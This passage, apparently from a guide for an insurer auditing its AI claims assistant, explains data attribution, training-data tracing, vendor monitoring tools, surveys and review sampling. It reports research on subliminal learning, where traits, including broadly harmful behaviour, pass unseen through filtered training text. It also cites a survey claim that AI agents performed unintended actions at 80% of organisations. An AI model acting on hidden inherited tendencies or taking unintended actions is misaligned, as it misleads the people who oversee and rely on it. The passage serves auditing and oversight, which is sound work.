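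MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every output, and each pass takes about as much computation as the training run itself (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). Thousands of outputs therefore require a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues reduce it by combining several outputs in one pass, which they tested on a language model with 92 million parameters. For a single disputed claim, though, one pass scores all 5,000 files and takes far less computation than 5,000 retrainings. MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't unless developers adjust them.

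Other methods can handle far larger models, but there is less evidence that their scores are right. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scored the 160 billion tokens used to train a model with eight billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that ordinary text search was better than that method at finding passages that state a given fact. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters and up to 3.8 million training examples. They needed as little as a twentieth of the storage used by an earlier method, LoGRA, and report quality at least as good. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can only weakly match what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data.

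Influence scores are therefore best used to choose what to test. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 50 highest-scoring files were memo files, while a random selection of 50 would contain an average of about 0.5. That would be a good reason to train again without the memo files and use the retrained models as evidence.

### Matching the wording with OLMoTrace

When a developer has published the training data, a much quicker method is to search it for the model's words. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI releases together with their data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

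1. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. An index in alphabetical order makes this fast, much as a dictionary lets a reader find a word without reading every page.
2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and have the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, and picks ten at random if there are more.
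4. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

For the largest of these models, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues tried it on 98 conversations and got results in 4.5 seconds on average. Another model judged the relevance of the retrieved documents on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

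These results show only resemblance, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. If the assistant writes "gradual leaks fall outside cover" and 900 web pages contain that sentence, OLMoTrace will display ten of them. The model would very likely have written the sentence without any one of those ten. A long, unusual match is better evidence. If a recommendation reproduces 40 words of another insurer's handbook, including a misprint, the training data almost certainly included a copy of the handbook. Even then, the matching wording may have nothing to do with why the model recommended refusal.

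The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can learn a rule and express it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match.

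An organisation that fine-tunes its own model can prepare for this problem by planting markers in the training data, an approach that Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Model Sourcing*. The insurer could add a different invented phrase to the files from each regional office. If one office's phrase appeared in a recommendation, the insurer would know that the model had learned from that office's files, but not whether those files had led to the refusal.

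### Subliminal learning

The insurer could have someone read the 5,000 files and delete any that mention the memo, but training data can also affect a model in ways that no reader would notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. That copy, the "student", chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In similar experiments, number sequences also passed on broadly harmful behaviour.

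Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love dolphins, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was weaker for other animals, at 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants. For owls, any difference could be due to chance.

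The effect is strongest when both models start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "you love owls" shifts the model's internal values in a consistent direction, and a student that learns to imitate the numbers this model writes acquires a similar shift. Because each model represents ideas differently, the same numbers have little of this effect on a different model. When Blank and colleagues shifted OLMo towards a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen, another open model, had written with that trait.

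The student's training method also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They also found that the student usually shows the trait only when given the same instructions as in training. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 98% of answers when given its training instructions and in 13% when given none.

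Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the part about LoRA. They found that, when trained on the same 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But other ways of restraining the training also strengthened the effect, as did more data, so LoRA isn't the only cause. They also found some weak transfer between different base models. Full fine-tuning lowers the risk but doesn't rule it out.

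An insurer could easily meet all the favourable conditions. Suppose its old assistant wrote the summaries in 2,000 of the 5,000 files, with the memo in its prompt. The insurer then fine-tunes the same base model with LoRA, under the same standing instructions it uses every day. Even if the insurer deletes the 50 memo files and every summary that mentions the memo, the remaining summaries might still carry some of the tendency to refuse that the memo caused. None of these experiments tested insurance decisions, and several traits didn't transfer at all, so the insurer should test whether this happens.

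Automatic filters don't solve the problem. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used keyword rules and GPT-4.1 to remove references to a trait, but models trained on the filtered data could still acquire it. The paper proposes a method for detecting such data. A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each training text and what instructions it was given. The insurer can then train one set of models on the assistant's summaries and another on summaries written by people, and compare their refusal rates, even if nobody can see what is wrong with the text.

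### What a vendor's public summary contains

With a hosted model, the insurer can't retrain the model, compute gradients or search the training data. But it can read the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

The European Commission's July 2025 template requires providers to state the types of data they used, the approximate size of the data and the latest date of collection. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains from which they collected the most text, normally the top 10%. They must also say whether they used licensed data, data from their own users, or text generated by other models.

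A customer can use the latest collection date to rule out documents too recent to have been in that training data. If the list of domains includes a trade site for insurers, the model may well have learned the usual exclusions from it. If the provider says it trained on customers' conversations, the insurer should ask whether those included its own claims.

The summary doesn't list individual documents or pages, and its size bands for text are wide, with one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It doesn't show how much weight the provider gave each source or what influenced any particular answer. A small site below the cut-off may not appear. For text that another model generated, the template covers which model the provider used but not the instructions that model had, which a customer worried about subliminal learning would also need to know.

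## Choosing monitoring tools and checking their claims

An organisation can build its own logs and removal tests, but many will look for a product that provides them. Vendors use words such as "visibility", "lineage" and "observability" for very different things, so buyers should sort products by the question each one helps them answer.

| Product | What it does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Data security posture management (DSPM) | Finds sensitive data across an organisation's systems and shows who can open it | Reach |
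| Identity governance | Keeps track of accounts and permissions, including those of AI agents | Reach |
| AI gateways and audit logs | Record the calls that pass through one point, or the files an account opens | Fetched data |
| Tracing platforms | Save the prompts, searches and tool calls of each run | Context |
| Data catalogues with lineage | Record where datasets and documents came from | Origin |
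| Grounding checks | Compare an answer with source texts | Support |
| Attribution features | Score passages by their effect on an answer | Influence, if the method removes or changes the passages |

### What three products record

Microsoft's Purview includes a DSPM product that also saves some prompts. Microsoft's *Data Security Posture Management application card* describes the product's "AI observability" feature as an inventory of AI apps and agents with recent activity, which shows how many are high-risk and how many had "sensitive interactions". In November 2025, Microsoft said the inventory included other companies' agents but gave risk levels only to agents on Microsoft's platforms. The insurer could use the feature to find out which assistants had handled bank details, but not whether those details changed a recommendation.

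The saved text also has gaps, which Microsoft's *Data Security Posture Management considerations* lists. Purview saves prompts and responses from other companies' AI apps only if a policy has content capture selected, and one of its ready-made policies leaves that option off. Purview shows no text for users whose mailboxes aren't in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. It also stops refreshing its Microsoft 365 data when an organisation hasn't opened the product for more than 60 days. An investigator who finds a blank field should check for these causes before concluding anything from it.

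Google Cloud sells a grounding check that compares an answer with a set of reference texts. The company's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a score from 0 to 1 for how closely they agree, with citations to the texts that support each claim. A claim that the texts only partly support doesn't count as grounded. The score measures whether the texts support the answer, not whether they influenced it. The insurer's recommendation could score well against P1, the policy clause, even though removing P1 didn't change how often the assistant refused. The check is still useful for catching a recommendation that says "two months" when the surveyor wrote "two weeks".

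Collibra sells a data catalogue with lineage, but it describes the product as showing more than it records. Collibra's *Data lineage for AI* claims that lineage identifies which document "produced" an answer, and *AI lineage tracking* promises that a user can start from a dataset and find "every decision it influenced". But Collibra's list of what the product records has only one entry for documents, "Documents or data pulled at inference", meaning whatever the system retrieved while working. For the household's claim, such a record would link all eight passages to the refusal. Collibra's wording would imply that all eight influenced it, although removing most of them made no detectable difference in the insurer's own tests.

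The same list would still be valuable with a more modest name. If the insurer needs every claim whose context contained a surveyor's faulty report, a catalogue that can search forward from the report to the claims will find them in minutes.

Other vendors blur access and use in the same way. BigID, which also sells DSPM software, advertises that it maps how AI models "access, process, and use data". A buyer should ask what the product records under "use" beyond what it records under "access". Future AGI is more candid, conceding in a post about lineage tools that lineage records can't prove that a particular document produced a particular sentence. It recommends narrowing the answer to a small, recorded set of candidates.

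A feature sold as attribution may not measure influence. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, a 2024 paper on a RAG system called RAGonite, notes that attribution usually relies only on how similar the answer is to each passage, which produces explanations that are plausible but not causal. RAGonite instead tests how the answer changes when passages are removed. A buyer can therefore ask a vendor whether its product ever reruns the model with a passage removed or changed. If it doesn't, the vendor should explain what its attribution score measures and show how well the score predicts the results of such reruns.

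### What the 2026 visibility surveys asked

Vendors often support their sales pitches with surveys showing that most companies lack "visibility" into AI. Three surveys from 2026, by SailPoint, BlackFog and Bitdefender, asked about different things.

SailPoint, which sells identity governance, had the polling company Censuswide survey 333 IT decision-makers in January, all at UK organisations with at least 7,500 employees. *Two-thirds of UK firms lack visibility over what staff share with AI* (Horton, 2026) reports that 67% of the organisations couldn't account for whether staff were sharing information through the organisation's own approved AI systems. ITPro's *UK firms left in the dark over what workers are sharing* changed this to not knowing what staff share with AI platforms in general, which is a different claim.

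A more alarming figure, that AI agents had performed unintended actions at 80% of organisations, may not come from these 333 people. Technology Reseller's *Critical Blind Spots for UK Organisations*, which carries SailPoint's announcement, presents it alongside the new results, but ITPro attributes it to an earlier SailPoint study. SailPoint's chief executive concludes that the underlying problem is identity, and his company sells identity security. Marketing for a separate survey of 340 leaders worldwide, SailPoint's *Horizons of Identity Security, 2026-2027* (2026), contrasts the 79% who run AI agents with the 2% who use "purpose-built security". That gap would include companies that control their agents well with ordinary security software.

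BlackFog sells software that stops data from leaving a company. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that Sapio Research surveyed 400 IT security decision-makers for BlackFog in September, half in the UK and half in the US, at companies with more than 500 employees. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) reports that 47% had experienced an exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool. An approved tool was involved in 77% of those cases, or about 36% of the whole sample. While 62% could identify which users or departments sent data to AI tools, only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left. BlackFog's chief executive recommends technical controls on what staff share, and his company would benefit if readers followed that advice.

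Bitdefender, a cybersecurity company, had the largest sample. Its *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) reports a Censuswide survey of 1,201 IT and security professionals, conducted between April and June at companies with at least 500 employees in six countries. Of the respondents, 51.8% said they had full visibility into employees' use of AI tools, both approved and unapproved, and 47.4% said they had partial visibility or none. Bitdefender's campaign page, *2026 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2026), describes the second group as the 47% who "lack visibility". But only 0.5% of managers and 4.5% of practitioners reported no visibility, and the sample had equal numbers of each, so about 2.5% overall had none and about 45% had partial visibility.

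Managers were more likely than practitioners to report full visibility (57.8% compared with 45.9%). With about 600 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The managers and practitioners may have worked at different companies, so the gap doesn't prove that managers are wrong about their own systems. It is still a good reason for a buyer to ask the people who run the logs as well as their managers.

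The published results from these three surveys mostly concern data that staff put into AI tools, while the insurer needs to know what its assistant does with data it already has. None of the results shows whether a company could tell what influenced an AI system's output. A company could give the best possible answer in all three surveys without knowing whether P6, the old handler's note, affected an output.

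Two other surveys deal more directly with controls on agents. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports on research by Delinea, another identity security vendor. Of those surveyed, 99.7% had a formal policy on which data AI tools may access, but only about 51% said their organisation checked access against the policy in real time. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The survey found that 43% of organisations run agents under shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under a person's identity. Both practices can make any access log less reliable. If an agent uses a person's identity, for example, the log might show that a handler opened P6 when her assistant did.

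### An acceptance test for a tool

A buyer can find out what a tool measures by trying it on cases with known answers. The insurer sets up a sealed copy of its assistant and invents 20 water-damage claims, which it doesn't show to the vendor. It places test documents directly in the prompts so the search engine can't leave them out. Before looking at the tool's scores, the insurer runs each claim 20 times with each test document and 20 times without it. It needs these runs because the assistant may ignore a document that ought to change its decision, and the tool would then be right to give that document a low score.

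| What the insurer does | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Has the assistant open 50 known files and leaves 50 similar files closed | The tool lists the 50 opened files, with the right account, time and version, and none of the others | Missing files show gaps in the log. Extra files suggest that the tool counts files the assistant could have opened, or that a search merely listed. |
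| Plants a plumber's report of a sudden burst, which turns most refusals into payments | The tool names the report as the main influence on the payment | The tool misses a strong influence, so the insurer shouldn't rely on it for weaker ones. |
| Plants a leaflet that repeats much of the recommendation's wording but doesn't change the verdict | The tool lists the leaflet in the context and gives it an influence near zero | The tool is scoring presence in the prompt or similar wording. |
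| Adds a scanned copy of the plumber's report | The tool treats the two copies as one source, or reports a large effect for the pair | If both score near zero, the tool probably removes one passage at a time. If each gets the full effect, it counts the same evidence twice. |

A tool that marks everything in the prompt as influential will always flag the plumber's report. This fault shows up only when we check the leaflet, which the tool will also flag even though it didn't influence the decision.

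The insurer should test each product against what its vendor promised. An audit log only has to pass the test with known files, and the insurer can reuse its log completeness test for this. A lineage tool should trace both copies of the plumber's report to the same original, but it doesn't have to score their influence. A tracing platform doesn't have to give the leaflet a score unless the vendor sold the platform as a way to see what drove a decision.

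A test on 20 claims can reveal a bad attribution tool, but it is too small to establish that a tool is good. A tool that picked at random between the plumber's report and the leaflet would be right on 10 of 20 claims on average, and on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If the tool is right on all 20, its true success rate on claims like these could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The insurer should also plant some documents that only tip a close decision, because the plumber's report is much easier to detect than most real passages. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the tool or the insurer changes its own model.

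### How many decisions to review

A tool that passes can explain only the decisions someone uses it on. Suppose 1% of the insurer's decisions rest on a wrong source, such as the withdrawn memo. If staff choose $n$ decisions at random, the chance of including at least one of these is $1 - 0.99^n$. For a 95% chance, they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

and therefore 299 decisions. The removal test takes about 200 model calls per decision, so testing them all takes 59,800 calls. At ten seconds each, that is about 166 hours one at a time, or a little over eight hours with 20 running in parallel. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

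| Share of decisions resting on a wrong source | Decisions to sample | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 |

A test can miss a faulty decision even when the sample includes it. If the test catches only 80% of faulty decisions, the insurer needs to sample 373 decisions for the same 95% chance of catching one. If the insurer tests 299 and finds nothing wrong, it can conclude only that the fault rate is probably below 1%, assuming the test misses nothing. With 100,000 claims a year, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 faulty decisions.

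The insurer can avoid most of the calls by having staff first read the passages in each claim's context and pick out the claims with doubtful ones. The 299 claims have 2,392 passages between them, which would take about 40 hours to read at a minute each. If staff find a doubtful passage in 40 claims, the insurer can run each of those claims 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it, which takes 1,600 calls. This shortcut misses errors that readers don't recognise and anything the model learned in training, so the insurer should also put a few of the other claims through the full test.

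If the assistant recommends refusing one claim in ten, a random sample of 299 decisions would include only about 30 refusals. An insurer mainly worried about wrongful refusals should take all 299 from the refusals.

Testing every case makes sense when there are few cases and each one matters a great deal. For example, if the insurer refuses 150 claims a year worth more than €50,000, testing them all takes 30,000 calls. It also makes sense to test every affected case after a known fault, as with the 300 claims that involved the faulty moisture meter. For large numbers of routine decisions, a random sample is better because it gives an estimate of the error rate. Testing only disputed decisions is reasonable when a mistake is minor and easy to reverse. But the insurer can't use disputed decisions to estimate how often its assistant goes wrong. They aren't representative, because a household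 that doesn't suspect an error won't complain.

### Whether reviewers catch more errors

Reviewers might judge a decision better if they can see the sources or an explanation. TechTarget warns that reviewers can end up approving recommendations without scrutiny when they don't understand the evidence behind them. That is plausible, but the article offers no data, and experiments have found that some kinds of help make reviewers worse at spotting errors.

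In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people do tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

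Sources have worked somewhat better than explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on the incorrect ones when the model provided sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 crowdworkers checked claims. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. Giving people both was no better than giving them search results alone.

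Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found this in experiments where people solved mazes with a simulated AI, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the task was and how much effort it took to use the explanation. Similarly, a handler can compare the surveyor's sentence about the leak with the clause it supposedly triggers in a few seconds, but a fluent paragraph about why the exclusion applies gives her little to check.

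None of these experiments involved claims handlers or showed people the results of removal tests, so the insurer has to find out whether such results help its handlers. It could plant errors in some of the recommendations they review, show removal-test results to half the handlers, and compare how many errors each group catches, correcting any missed errors before a decision goes out. To detect an increase from 50% to 70% of errors caught, it would need about 93 reviews of faulty recommendations in each group, and more if each handler does many of them, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. The insurer should also count the sound recommendations that each group overturns, because handlers can catch more errors just by rejecting more recommendations.
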